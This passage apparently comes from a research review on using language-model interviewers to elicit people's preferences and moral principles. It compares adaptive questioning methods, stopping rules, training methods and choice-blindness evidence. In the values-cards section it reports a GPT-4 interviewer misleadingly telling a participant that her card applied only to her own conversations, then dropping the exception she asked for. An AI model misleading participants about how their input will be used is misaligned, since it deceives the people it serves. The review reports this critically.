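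The questions such an interviewer asks depend heavily on which language model runs it. De Lima and Yang tested 11 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They paired each of 142 short arguments about controversial topics with 71 possible interview objectives, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the argument was worth pursuing. The models agreed only loosely, with most pairwise correlations between 0.20 and 0.60. One small model's correlations with the others never exceeded 0.22.

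At each step of a simulated 100-step interview, a model scored seven views that the respondent might hold, and the program asked about the one with the highest score. One model covered 23 topics on average and another covered 45, though the instructions included nothing about breadth or depth. Two companies using the same prompt with different models could therefore run quite different interviews, one covering a few subjects repeatedly and the other covering many briefly.

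The models also tended to repeat themselves unless they were told that repeated information is less valuable. With that statement in the prompt, seeing the earlier conversation cut one 14-billion-parameter model's score for near-duplicates of confirmed views from 0.82 to 0.26. Without it, the same history only lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.89. Some smaller models ignored repetition either way. Anyone who prompts an interviewer should therefore include this statement and check that it works. In these simulations, a coin toss decided whether the respondent confirmed each view, so the experiment shows what the models pursue but not which of them would understand a person better.

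A small experiment with real people gives little reason to expect much from follow-up questions that a language model is prompted to choose. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model ask 26 people the same kinds of core questions, then three to five follow-ups of its own choosing. They also answered four fixed follow-ups. A second model used the transcripts to predict their answers to 25 dilemmas. It was right 40.2% of the time with the adaptive follow-ups and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

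Su and colleagues told their interviewer to follow up whatever seemed unclear, inconsistent, emotionally charged or characteristic of the person. Those topics are sensible for getting to know someone, but the interviewer had no information about which dilemmas the person would face. Poorly targeted questions may partly explain why the adaptive follow-ups didn't help. They can't fully explain it, because the fixed follow-ups asked about forced compromises and broken rules, which are closer to the dilemmas, and those didn't help either.

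### Adding a calculation

To calculate information gain, a program needs a prior and likelihoods, which no one supplies in a real interview. Hybrid methods get them from a language model. In BED-LLM, the model proposes a varied set of hypotheses about the person, discards any that conflict with her earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. It also proposes several questions and estimates how she would answer each one if a given hypothesis were true. The program then asks the question with the highest expected information gain and repeats the process after she answers.

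The filtering step is there because Choudhury and colleagues found that language models use evidence poorly when it is only in the prompt. Even GPT-4o often suggested hypotheses that earlier answers had ruled out, and it narrowed its guesses to a few too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation grew longer. Adding the calculation raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask questions. It also improved film recommendations, but by less.

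Language models played the respondents in those tests. This matters more for films than for 20 Questions, where a question such as whether a famous person is European has a fixed answer. A real viewer may not know what she wants to watch, or may answer the same question differently a week later.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) tested a hybrid system, OPEN, on real people. GPT-4 first named ten features of news articles, such as whether the article discusses science, and ranked them by likely importance. A program then kept many possible sets of weights for those features, each describing a reader the person might be. At every turn, it considered all 990 possible choices between two options with two features each and picked the most informative. GPT-4 turned that choice into an ordinary question with made-up articles. After each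 answer, the program assigned more probability to the sets of weights that fit the answer.

About 40 people used each version for five minutes and then made 15 choices between real New York Times articles. The researchers scored each method on how much and how early its predictions improved. OPEN's comparisons worked better than those GPT-4 selected on its own. OPEN's weights also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers. Both findings favour keeping an explicit estimate of what the person wants.

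Handa and colleagues report that GPT-4's open-ended questions did best, far outperforming pairwise choices, including those OPEN had selected. A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, however well a program selects the pair. An answer like "I read anything about football but skip the transfer gossip" gives much more, and includes a distinction that may not be among the ten features. In an interview with free-text answers, the format of the questions may therefore matter more than how well they are selected.

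*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends investment portfolios. The system can ask users to choose between portfolios, say which consideration matters more to them, or state any firm rules they have, and it compares all these questions by expected information gain. It uses free-text remarks to update the same weights as the answers to its questions. If a user raises something that none of its dimensions covers, it can propose a new dimension. Its priors come from a national survey of investors, so it starts with a different prior for a retiree than for a 25-year-old.

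In simulations with five invented investors, regret was the gap in value between the best portfolio for an investor and the one the system recommended. After one turn, average regret was 0.28 for GUIDE and 0.68 for OPEN. After five turns, GUIDE's average was 0.04, more than 90% below OPEN's.

The variety of questions can't explain the head start, because a version of GUIDE limited to choices between portfolios, with the same prior and the same ability to find new dimensions, also began at 0.28. Variety sometimes did harm later. For two of the five investors, the full system's regret rose again after its early low point, and the simpler version ended with better recommendations. Tiwari and colleagues think a late question of an unfamiliar type can look informative but worsen an estimate that was already good.

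A language model also played these investors, and each had a hidden set of additive weights, much like the weights GUIDE tries to recover. Real investors may not have preferences of that form. The simulations were a necessary step and showed that GUIDE can quickly find such weights when they exist, but tests with people have yet to show whether real investors have them.

### Working from a question bank

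Methods with explicit selection usually can't invent new questions, but researchers can learn the likelihoods from the recorded answers of thousands of earlier respondents. Wang and Zollo's adaptive elicitation framework uses this approach and selects the question expected to narrow its simulated answers the most, a criterion similar to expected predictive information gain.

People can also inspect a fixed bank of questions. *Equitable Evaluation via Elicitation* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) uses Wang and Zollo's approach to find out what skills job-seekers have, including those who are too modest to list them. People wrote every question, so an auditor can read the whole bank in advance, and no applicant will face a question that a language model made up on the spot. The selector looks several questions ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue after each candidate question,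 and training rewards it for questions that lead to confident predictions. However, Du and colleagues trained it on synthetic applicants, and rewarding confidence works only if another part of the system reliably checks whether that confidence is justified.

The most detailed recent test is in *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026). Their system summarises a person's survey answers as 32 numbers and estimates its uncertainty about each. To choose a question, it uses that uncertainty to sample 64 plausible versions of the person, predicts how each would answer, and picks the question with the highest expected predictive information gain. It then uses the 32 numbers to steer a language model's answers towards the person's own. Xu and colleagues used the system to study when an interview should end.

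### When to stop

The crudest stopping rule is to ask everyone the same number of questions. That number will be too high for people with simple views and too low for people whose views have many exceptions.

Computerised adaptive tests commonly stop when the standard error of a person's score falls below 0.30. If scores in the population have a standard deviation of 1, that corresponds to a reliability of 1 − 0.30² = 0.91. This rule guarantees a precise score even when a less precise one would do. GUIDE instead stops when further precision would not change its advice. It ranks all the portfolios under each plausible set of weights and ends the interview once those rankings have largely agreed for several turns in a row. Chajewska and colleagues' prenatal program used a similar rule, and Boutilier's version would also have counted the burden of answering against asking another question.

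VISTA's rule looks at the best question still available. It stops when

$$\max_q \mathrm{EPIG}_t(q)\;<\;\varepsilon\,\max_q \mathrm{EPIG}_0(q)$$

where $t$ is the number of questions asked so far. In words, the interview ends once the best remaining question is worth less than some fraction $\varepsilon$ of what the best question was worth to begin with. Xu and colleagues chose the fraction using a separate group of respondents.

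The example about confidences shows how this works when the score is information about the rule and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3. The first question was worth 0.65 bits, so the threshold is 0.3 × 0.65, or about 0.19 bits. After a yes to A, question B is worth 0.71 bits, so the interviewer asks it. After a no, B is worth only 0.16 bits, and if the bank contains nothing better, the interview ends after one question.

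Xu and colleagues tested the rule by replaying the recorded answers of 848 British and American respondents to the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. The system saw an answer only after choosing the question, and then had to predict answers it had never been shown. One question gave 43.5% of the improvement in prediction that came from a respondent's full set of answers, and two questions gave 70.1%. The rule stopped after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, when it had reached 93.5% of that improvement. Continuing to ten questions brought no significant gain.

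Computerised adaptive testing did much worse on the same data. It stopped after 6.7 questions at the usual threshold, and even the best of five thresholds achieved only 42% of the possible improvement. The tested version places everyone on a single scale, but no single scale captures views on religion, immigration, science and trust.

On PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans about their opinions and their general beliefs about the world, the two methods were much closer. Adaptive testing was ahead at three questions and VISTA was ahead at ten, and Xu and colleagues call the overall result a tie. VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 available questions, having achieved 62.5% of the possible improvement. The adaptive test's stopping rule never took effect because its standard error stayed at about twice the threshold, so it asked nearly all of the ten questions allowed. It achieved 58.3%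 of the possible improvement, which is statistically indistinguishable from VISTA's result.

These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. On the World Values Survey, VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than the best version of adaptive testing. If that is about half of the possible improvement, then answering the whole questionnaire improves predictions by only about three points. People's answers are easy to guess from what most others say, so a personal model can add little.

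The comparison also doesn't isolate the choice of questions. Each system made its own predictions from the answers it had collected, so VISTA may have done better partly because it used its answers better. Xu and colleagues argue that the questions must explain the difference, at least in a simulated test about food, because the systems were equally accurate before asking anything. But two systems that are equally accurate at first can still differ in how well they learn from an answer.

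### When adaptive questions pay

VISTA was tested against another adaptive method, so that comparison doesn't show whether adapting is better than asking everyone the same questions. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) provides the best evidence on that. It used real people's answers to a different version of the World Values Survey to compare adaptive questions with a fixed set that the same statistical model chose for everyone.

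The candidate models of a person are 2,058 personas, each based on a real American who had answered more than 500 questions about themselves. GPT-5-mini estimated the probability that each persona would give each of the four possible answers to every survey question. A new respondent starts with some probability of resembling each persona, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after every answer, as it did for the three rules about confidences. The adaptive version picks the question expected to leave the least uncertainty about the respondent's answers to five target questions. The fixed version uses the same standard but picks all its questions beforehand.

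The next table shows how well each predicted the targets. The score is log loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the system gave to the answer the person chose. Lower is better, and treating all four answers as equally likely would score 1.386. About 17,700 respondents were real, and the simulated ones came from the personas themselves.

| Questions asked | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 86 (all) |
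|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real people, adaptive** | 1.019 | 1.006 | 1.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| **Real people, fixed set** | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.991 | 0.977 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| **Simulated people, adaptive** | 1.089 | 1.068 | 1.055 | 1.043 | 1.026 | 1.011 | 1.006 |
| **Simulated people, fixed set** | 1.104 | 1.094 | 1.080 | 1.074 | 1.057 | 1.029 | 1.006 |

With simulated people, adaptive questions scored higher than a fixed set at every length until both methods had asked everything. With real people, they scored higher at 5 and 10 questions but lower from 15 to 50. (The paper's text puts adaptive questions ahead up to 15, but its figures show the fixed set ahead at that point.) Su and colleagues cite this result when they write that adaptive querying does better only when few questions are asked. The best score for real people came from a fixed set of 20 questions,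 which did better than asking all 86.

Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal to an incorrect model of people. Each simulated respondent was one of the 2,058 personas, so narrowing the field quickly was always a good idea, but no real respondent matches any persona exactly. Adaptive selection can then bias the record, because an interviewer that has narrowed the field to the wrong personas keeps asking questions that distinguish between them and may never ask the one that would expose the mistake.

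The same thing could happen with the three rules. Suppose the woman holds a fourth, that the assistant may pass on a confidence if the person who shared it wouldn't mind. She says no to question A because she imagines someone who insisted on secrecy. The interviewer concludes with 90% confidence that her rule is "never", rates B as hardly worth asking, and stops. A fixed survey would include B anyway. She would say yes, since nobody would mind a friend saving money, an answer the interviewer's model had given only a 9% chance. A designer who saw that answer would have reason to suspect that his list was missing something, even though the model had rated the question as nearly worthless.

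Overconfident likelihoods make this much worse. In one variation, Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini's probabilities with its single most likely answer, and allowed a 10% chance of any other. The loss rose from 1.22 after five adaptive questions to 1.40 after 20, and the latter is worse than treating the four answers as equally likely. The extra questions made the system more confident in the wrong persona, so a stopping rule based on its confidence would have ended the interview despite the error.

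The gaps between adaptive and fixed questions are all small. After 20 questions, the fixed set typically gave a real person's answer a probability of 37.6%, compared with 36.8% for the adaptive version. After five questions, the adaptive version was ahead by about as little. The fixed set was also a good one. Twenty questions picked at random and put to everyone scored 1.036, worse than either, so comparing adaptive questions with a badly designed survey would make them look more useful than they are.

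This study and the VISTA study both replayed answers that people had given to an ordinary survey. The data are real, but this method assumes that people would have answered the same way whatever questions came before. Nobody in either study took an interview in which a program jumped from religion to taxes to get a more informative answer. The answers were also multiple-choice. The program can score a question in advance only if it can list the possible replies, which is hard for an open question like "why did you give that a 2?", where the reason might involve a husband or a tablet.

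For multiple-choice questions, adaptive selection looks most useful when people will answer about ten or fewer and the designer has good data on how similar people respond. If there is room for 20 questions, the designer should first replay old answers through both an adaptive and a fixed version, as Wang and colleagues did, to see whether a well-chosen fixed set does better. This requires no new interviews.

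## Getting from particular answers to underlying principles

The numerical example about confidences started with three candidate rules. In a real interview, the interviewer has to work such rules out from the person's judgements of a few cases and the reasons they give. One way to do this has six steps:

1. Ask what should happen in a concrete case.
2. Ask why.
3. Write down at least two principles that fit both the answer and the reason.
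4. Construct a case in which those principles lead to different decisions, and ask about it.
5. Drop or revise any principle that got the new case wrong, or add an exception to it. Go back to step 4 if more than one principle is left.
6. Read the result back and ask what is wrong with it.

The following conversation is invented. Everyone in an office talks to the same AI assistant, and the interviewer wants to know when one employee, Martin, thinks the assistant should pass on something a colleague told it in confidence.

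The interviewer starts with a case in which a colleague has told the assistant that she is looking for another job, and her manager asks the assistant whether she is likely to stay. Martin says, "It should keep quiet." When the interviewer asks why, he says, "It's her news. She decides who gets to hear it."

At least three principles fit this answer. Martin may think the assistant should keep every confidence, keep them unless someone could get hurt, or keep them only from people with power over the person who confided. To find out which he holds, the interviewer asks what should happen if a friend on the colleague's team asks the same question. "Still no," says Martin. The interviewer then describes a driver who is about to take out the delivery van and tells the assistant in confidence that his new tablets make him drowsy. "Then it has to tell somebody," says Martin. "He could kill someone."

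| Principle | Manager asks if she is leaving | Friend asks if she is leaving | Drowsy driver is about to set off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep every confidence** | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Keep quiet |
| **Keep confidences unless someone could get hurt** | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Tell someone |
| **Keep confidences only from people with power over the person** | Keep quiet | May tell | May tell |
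| **Martin's answer** | Keep quiet | Keep quiet | Tell someone |

Only the second principle fits all three answers. The interviewer then checks for exceptions by asking whether the assistant should go straight to the dispatcher. Martin says, "No, it should tell him to hand over the keys, and only go to the dispatcher if he won't." The interviewer adds this to the principle and reads it back: the assistant keeps confidences unless someone could get hurt, and even then gives the person a chance to put things right before telling anyone else. Martin corrects the last part, saying the assistant should tell only whoever can stop the person, not the whole office.

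### Many principles fit the same answers

Martin's answers also fit a principle that the interviewer didn't think of: the assistant should keep people's private lives private but report problems with how they do their jobs. Under this principle, it would keep a colleague's job search secret but report one who drives a company van while drowsy. The interviewer could have distinguished this principle from Martin's final rule, which is about people getting hurt, by asking about a colleague who admits to leaving early on Fridays. Leaving early hurts nobody, so the assistant would keep the secret under Martin's final rule but report the colleague under the other principle.

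This problem is common, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the assistant will face ten kinds of situation and must either keep quiet or tell someone in each. There are $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible sets of decisions. Each answer from Martin halves the number, so his three answers leave $2^7$ = 128. In general, $k$ answers about $n$ situations leave $2^{n-k}$ possibilities. Most of the 128 are arbitrary combinations that no one would believe in, but the interviewer has to decide which ones are plausible, and it considered only three principles. Martin's reasons narrow the possibilities further. "He could kill someone" suggests that he is concerned about harm rather than job performance, if that is the real reason for his answer.

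An interviewer that starts with a short list of simple principles will often start with the wrong ones, because people's actual rules can be more complicated than anything on the list. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law had 21 people judge whether a simulated farm worker was behaving respectfully while it picked apples near other workers' orchards. Together, the participants used 12 features of its behaviour. One person cared only about whether it stayed in its own part of the farm, while three people considered seven features each. Only one pair of participants relied on the same set, and most people combined features using conditions and priorities, such as whether the worker had collected rubbish before it picked apples.

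The interviewer can reduce this risk by asking for a case where the stated principle would give the wrong result. People don't always anticipate such cases. One participant in Li and colleagues' experiments wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu" a few minutes later.

### Questions compared with written descriptions

That participant belonged to a group who described their preferences in writing, without an interviewer. Li and colleagues tested whether a language model's questions would do better. They gave each of 388 people up to five minutes with one method. GPT-4 asked each person it interviewed only one of three types of question. On the ethics of stealing bread, these were generated examples (stealing from a large company to feed your family), yes-or-no questions (whether it is ethical if you could pay but the shop is closed) or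 open-ended questions (how hunger or poverty affects the answer). In pilot tests, people also conversed freely with the model, but it repeated itself and lost track of the task.

There were three tasks. Afterwards, participants judged a set of test cases that neither they nor the model had seen during the questioning.

| Task | Test cases | Comparison methods |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommending articles** | 16 articles | Writing a description; rating randomly chosen articles; rating articles that a program chose for variety |
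| **Deciding when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread** | 28 situations | Writing a description |
| **Recognising well-formed email addresses** | 54 addresses | Writing a description |

Each combination of method and task had between 19 and 31 participants. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to a participant's actual answer after reading what they had said or written. If GPT-4 gave "yes" an 80% chance, the score was 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The researchers subtracted the score GPT-4 got with no information about the person, and repeated the calculation after every minute of questioning. A method that improved the predictions early therefore scored higher overall than one that reached the same level only at the end.

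For articles, open-ended questions did significantly better than all three comparison methods. For email addresses, they also beat written descriptions, but those descriptions had made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information. Generated examples were the only interactive method that did significantly better than having no information on the email task.

On the moral task, open-ended questions did only as well as written descriptions. Yes-or-no questions did better, but with about 30 people per method the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues counted ten comparisons between interactive methods and written descriptions across the tasks. The interactive method did better in seven when speed was taken into account and in six when it wasn't. So part of the benefit was speed, and questions asked after the first few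 minutes added little.

The moral result matters most for an interviewer looking for principles, because the moral task was the only one of the three about principles. People may be able to write down a moral view about as well as a model can draw it out, and participants' ratings fit this explanation. Those who had written a description of their taste in articles rated its coverage 5.3 out of 7 on average, but only 3.9 after seeing the test cases. For descriptions of their views on stealing bread, the average fell less, from 5.4 to 4.8.

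GPT-4 also carried out only part of the six-step procedure. It asked about new cases, but it never proposed a principle for the person to reject, and it predicted their judgements directly from the transcript. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about the full procedure.

The results on effort favour the questions more clearly. Participants rated how mentally demanding their method was from 1 to 7, and generally found answering questions no harder than writing a description. Judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions were the easiest. People also said that the questions raised things they hadn't considered, more so for stolen bread and email addresses than for articles. Questions may therefore get a similar result from people who wouldn't write a long description of their values.

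Li and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. They checked some results with Mixtral, an open-weight model, and with GPT-4o. Much stronger models have since superseded all three. Mixtral's overall scores were similar to GPT-4's, but its questions tended to stay too long on one subject. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, its questions were about little else for more than ten turns. When he asked to talk about running instead, the next question was whether he had read about how running could help people prepare for emergencies.

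A newer model was not always better at interpreting the answers. One participant said an email address didn't need a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted an address that had one. GPT-4 predicted this correctly, but GPT-4o treated the earlier answer as a rule against the full stop and predicted a rejection. The participant had only said the full stop was unnecessary, so a system that turns answers into principles has to distinguish "not required" from "not allowed".

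### Training a model to ask

Li and colleagues relied entirely on instructions in a prompt. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to ask better questions by having it learn from its own most successful conversations. The researchers first had GPT-4 invent 110 people, such as the owner of a struggling bistro in Brooklyn, and paired them with 550 everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview, to make 25,500 combinations. For each one, GPT-4 read the description of the person and wrote an ideal answer to the request.

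The small model, Mistral 7B, saw only the request. It asked up to three questions, and another language model answered in the role of the invented person. The researchers simulated ten such conversations for each combination and kept the one that scored highest on

$$\log p_0(g\mid t,s)$$

where $t$ is the request, $s$ is the conversation, $g$ is the ideal answer, and $p_0$ is the probability that the original, untrained model would produce that answer. A question about the bistro owner's work makes an answer tailored to her more likely, so a conversation containing it scores well. The researchers trained the model on the winning conversations and repeated the process. They also trained it on its own final answers, because a model trained only on questions forgot how to answer and just kept asking.

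After two rounds, GPT-4 judged the trained model's final answers better than the original model's in 72% of cases. Much of this gain seems to have come from making better use of people's answers rather than from asking better questions. When the original model wrote answers using the trained model's conversations, it beat its own earlier answers at most 57% of the time, and after a third round the advantage disappeared. Andukuri and colleagues attribute this to the original model never having learned to use the conversation.

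STaR-GATE learns only from good conversations. *TO-GATE* (Dou and Liu, 2026) also used the worst of the ten, training the model to make the best conversation more likely and the worst less likely. It applied a separate measure of success to the final answers. In comparisons with the untrained model, TO-GATE won 83.15% of the time and STaR-GATE 73.83%. With a different small model, Gemma 7B, the figures were 81.50% and 77.76%. Removing the training on good and bad question sequences lowered TO-GATE's win rate by 5.65 percentage points, and removing the special treatment of final answers lowered it by 2.15, so the questions mattered more in this case.

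Dou and Liu had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers in both orders. With Mistral, TO-GATE won 89.9% of comparisons when its answer came first but only 76.3% when it came second.

As its title suggests, *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instead uses Bayesian methods to choose what to ask. It argues that a system rewarded only at the end of each conversation has to simultaneously learn how people's preferences fit together and how to ask about them, which can take exponentially many examples.

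Neither STaR-GATE nor TO-GATE has been shown to find a real person's principles. Both were trained by rewarding conversations that led to a suitable answer about wine or job interviews, and language models played all the people. Li and colleagues tested whether such simulations predict which questioning method will work best with humans. The simulations did so for articles and email addresses, but not for moral judgements. A company that wants to train an interviewer on moral questions would therefore have to test it on people before trusting its simulated win rate.

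### Values cards and the moral graph

A system can predict someone's judgements without a written principle, but having one makes its account of those judgements much easier to correct. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, had GPT-4 interview people until it could write one of their values on a card. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend, you might check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the second check reflects a value. A values card has a title, a short summary and a list of the things that make up the value.

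The researchers recruited 500 Americans who were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl asking whether to have an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his homework, and someone asking about the weapons used by the January 6 rioters. Participants said what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

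Many people started with a rule or a slogan. The interviewer could then ask what good the rule protects, when the person had lived by it, or what someone they admire would pay attention to in the same situation. Almost all participants (97%) got a card. The whole process, including later comparisons between values, took a median of 15 minutes.

A transcript in the paper shows how this can go wrong. One woman wrote that an abortion would be murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. When the interviewer asked about her own experience, she said that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion, but that she now turns to the Bible for guidance. The interviewer produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs.

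At least two principles fitted what she had said. ChatGPT could support Christians in their faith, or it could support everyone in theirs. The interviewer had chosen the second, which she rejected because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their religion would violate her own. Asking her about a Muslim user would have revealed this before the interviewer wrote the card.

Reading the card back exposed the mistake, but the interviewer didn't correct it. It told her twice that the card concerned only her own conversations with ChatGPT, which was misleading because the project was collecting values to guide a model that many people would share. When she accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians", the interviewer thanked her and ended the conversation without adding the exception. Klingefjord and colleagues present the exchange as a success because it moved from an ideological statement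 to something more personal, but it failed at the fifth step of the six-step procedure.

The researchers then merged duplicate cards, which left 85 values, and linked these into what they call a moral graph. For pairs of values that seemed related, GPT-4 wrote a short story about someone who moves from one value to the other. In one, a parent who wanted to instil discipline comes to think that sparking a child's curiosity achieves the same purpose better. Participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers added an arrow from the first value to the second, labelled with the kind of situation it applied to. The finished graph had 100 arrows.

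The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values. If some people think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, then C gets some credit from both groups. In the abortion scenario, women with relevant experience expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As more people took part, it rose in this ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. The researchers hope the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts first, though this is a single example.

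The researchers report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. When asked about merged cards, 95% said theirs still represented them well. Participants also rated the process above two exercises on Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's statements. But these results all measure approval, and no one used the cards to predict how their owners would judge a new case.

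The closest thing to such a test checked whether the values applied beyond the question that had prompted them. Participants saw a mixture of cards and picked those that would be wise for their own scenario. They chose cards from other scenarios 38.3% of the time and cards from the same scenario 38.2% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values generalise. But many of the cards may have been so broad that people would approve of them almost anywhere, in which case they would give a model little guidance.

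A persuasive story could also sway people's answers, as the researchers acknowledge. They had GPT-4 make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, then asked people whether it was one. An interviewer that uses stories to compare principles should at least write one for each direction of change and check whether people agree with both.

### Reflecting before the model predicts

Blair and colleagues did check their interviews against people's judgements. Participants watched a few varied recordings of the farm worker and said whether it was being respectful and why. The system then used GPT-3.5, an older model than GPT-4, to guess which features each participant was relying on and suggest others to consider. Participants replied and could revise their earlier judgements, which a third of them did.

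Next came the recording that the model was least sure about. If it gave probabilities $p_1$ to "respectful" and $p_0$ to "disrespectful", its uncertainty was

$$U=1-|p_1-p_0|$$

A recording with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an uncertainty of 0.2, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the system would ask about the second. The participant explained their judgement of the chosen recording too. GPT-3.5 then used the entire conversation to judge new recordings on the participant's behalf, acting as a personal reward model that could in principle train the farm worker to behave as the participant wanted.

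For comparison, the researchers ran a version without the guesses and suggestions, which comes close to testing the third step of the procedure on its own. The full version predicted participants' judgements with 68% accuracy and the reduced version with 59%, where chance is 50%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option could harm someone. The full version was 65% accurate and the reduced version 53%, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

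The conversation's advantage over simple labels was less consistent. In the farm study, a small neural network trained on 30 of a person's judgements reached 59%, and the conversation did better with only four examples. In the car study, the same kind of network reached 79%, compared with 65% for the conversation. That network received each dilemma as a list of 26 numbers describing the situation. When someone has already named the relevant features, a batch of judgements may be enough.

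Labelling was also faster. Participants in the car study took about 12 minutes to judge 50 dilemmas, so 30 would have taken about 7 minutes, while the conversation took more than 18 minutes. Blair and colleagues correctly describe their method as needing fewer examples, but respondents probably care more about how long it takes.

The gain from reflection also has two possible explanations. The model may have captured participants' definitions of respect more accurately, or participants may have adopted definitions it had suggested. They judged the test cases after the conversation, and several said that the system's suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. The researchers would have needed participants' judgements from before the conversation to tell the two explanations apart.

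### Are the reasons real?

The procedure relies on the reasons people give, but people can be very good at explaining decisions they didn't make. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave people a paper survey about moral principles and current controversies, then used a magic trick to reverse two of each person's answers. When asked to discuss their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and participants often argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

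*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an earlier experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked which was more attractive, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked for an explanation. People could be led to explain why they preferred the face they had rejected.

If Martin could have defended the opposite view just as fluently, he may have made up his explanation when the interviewer asked for it. His approval of the final principle would then be weak evidence too. People who don't notice that their own answer has been reversed may also not notice if an interviewer subtly misstates their principle.

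One reply is that these experiments misled people about what they had chosen, so they show that people can defend a view they wrongly believe is theirs, not that they invent the reasons for their real choices. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the trick with political statements in Argentina. People were less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, which suggests that they still registered something. An interviewer could therefore ask how sure someone is of a principle and follow up if they are unsure.

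Researchers have also measured how well people know their own reasons. They ask people how much each feature of the options mattered, then compare their answers with the weights that best explain their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports average correlations between 0.57 and 0.86 across its studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the method they had used to decide, two to three times as many as expected by chance. Earlier work found lower correlations, typically between 0.40 and 0.70, according to *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools.

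A correlation of 0.40 means that people's stated weights account for only 16% of the variation in the weights inferred from their choices, while a correlation of 0.86 means they account for 74%. The reasons people give are therefore informative, but an interviewer can't assume that any particular one is right. Most of this evidence comes from choices between options with a few listed features, and reporting a moral principle with exceptions is probably harder.

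How reliable an answer is also depends on what the interviewer asks about. Sceptics often cite the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who argued that people frequently misreport the causes of their behaviour. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that the two also held that people know a good deal about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. On this view, Martin is a better authority on what the assistant should do about the driver than on why he thinks so. When his reasons and judgements conflict, the interviewer should usually doubt the reasons first.

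The fourth step of the procedure can catch such conflicts. Martin first said the assistant should keep quiet because the news was his colleague's and she should decide who heard it. By the same reasoning, the assistant should have kept quiet about the driver's tablets, which were his own business. Martin's answer about the van showed that this reason was at best incomplete, whether or not he had made it up on the spot. The final principle should also be tested on cases that weren't used to form it, particularly since Su and colleagues conclude that interviews reveal people's traits more than their decision rules.

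Even a principle that Martin invented during the interview could be useful. He may never have thought before about what an office assistant should do with secrets. If he considers the rule for a week and still wants the assistant to follow it, a designer can treat it as an instruction. But a researcher can't use it as evidence of what employees thought before the interview.

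## Cost and coverage compared with a fixed survey

Martin's interview took about six questions and produced a rule for one person. To learn what everyone in his office wants, somebody would have to interview each of them or send them all the same survey. The choice depends on each method's cost, depth and coverage. Depth is how fully an interview records one person's views and reasons. Coverage is how many of the considerations that matter to the group come up in at least one interview.

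Follow-ups add depth. They can also improve coverage, but so can asking more people. Suppose 5% of people share a tablet with someone who shouldn't see their health details. A fixed open question gets 30% of them to mention it, and an interviewer that follows up gets 60%. The chance $p$ that a randomly chosen person brings it up is then 1.5% with the fixed question and 3% with the interview. The chance that it comes up at least once among $n$ people is

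$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Asking 24 people the fixed question turns up a rare consideration 30% of the time, and interviewing 24 people turns it up 52% of the time. But if an interview costs two and a half times as much, the same money pays for asking 60 people the fixed question, which raises the chance of finding the consideration to 60%. For rare considerations, follow-ups improve coverage per dollar only if they raise each person's chance of mentioning one by a larger factor than they raise the cost. The exception is a consideration that nobody mentions without a follow-up, because asking more people the fixed question will never find it.

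### What there is to pay for

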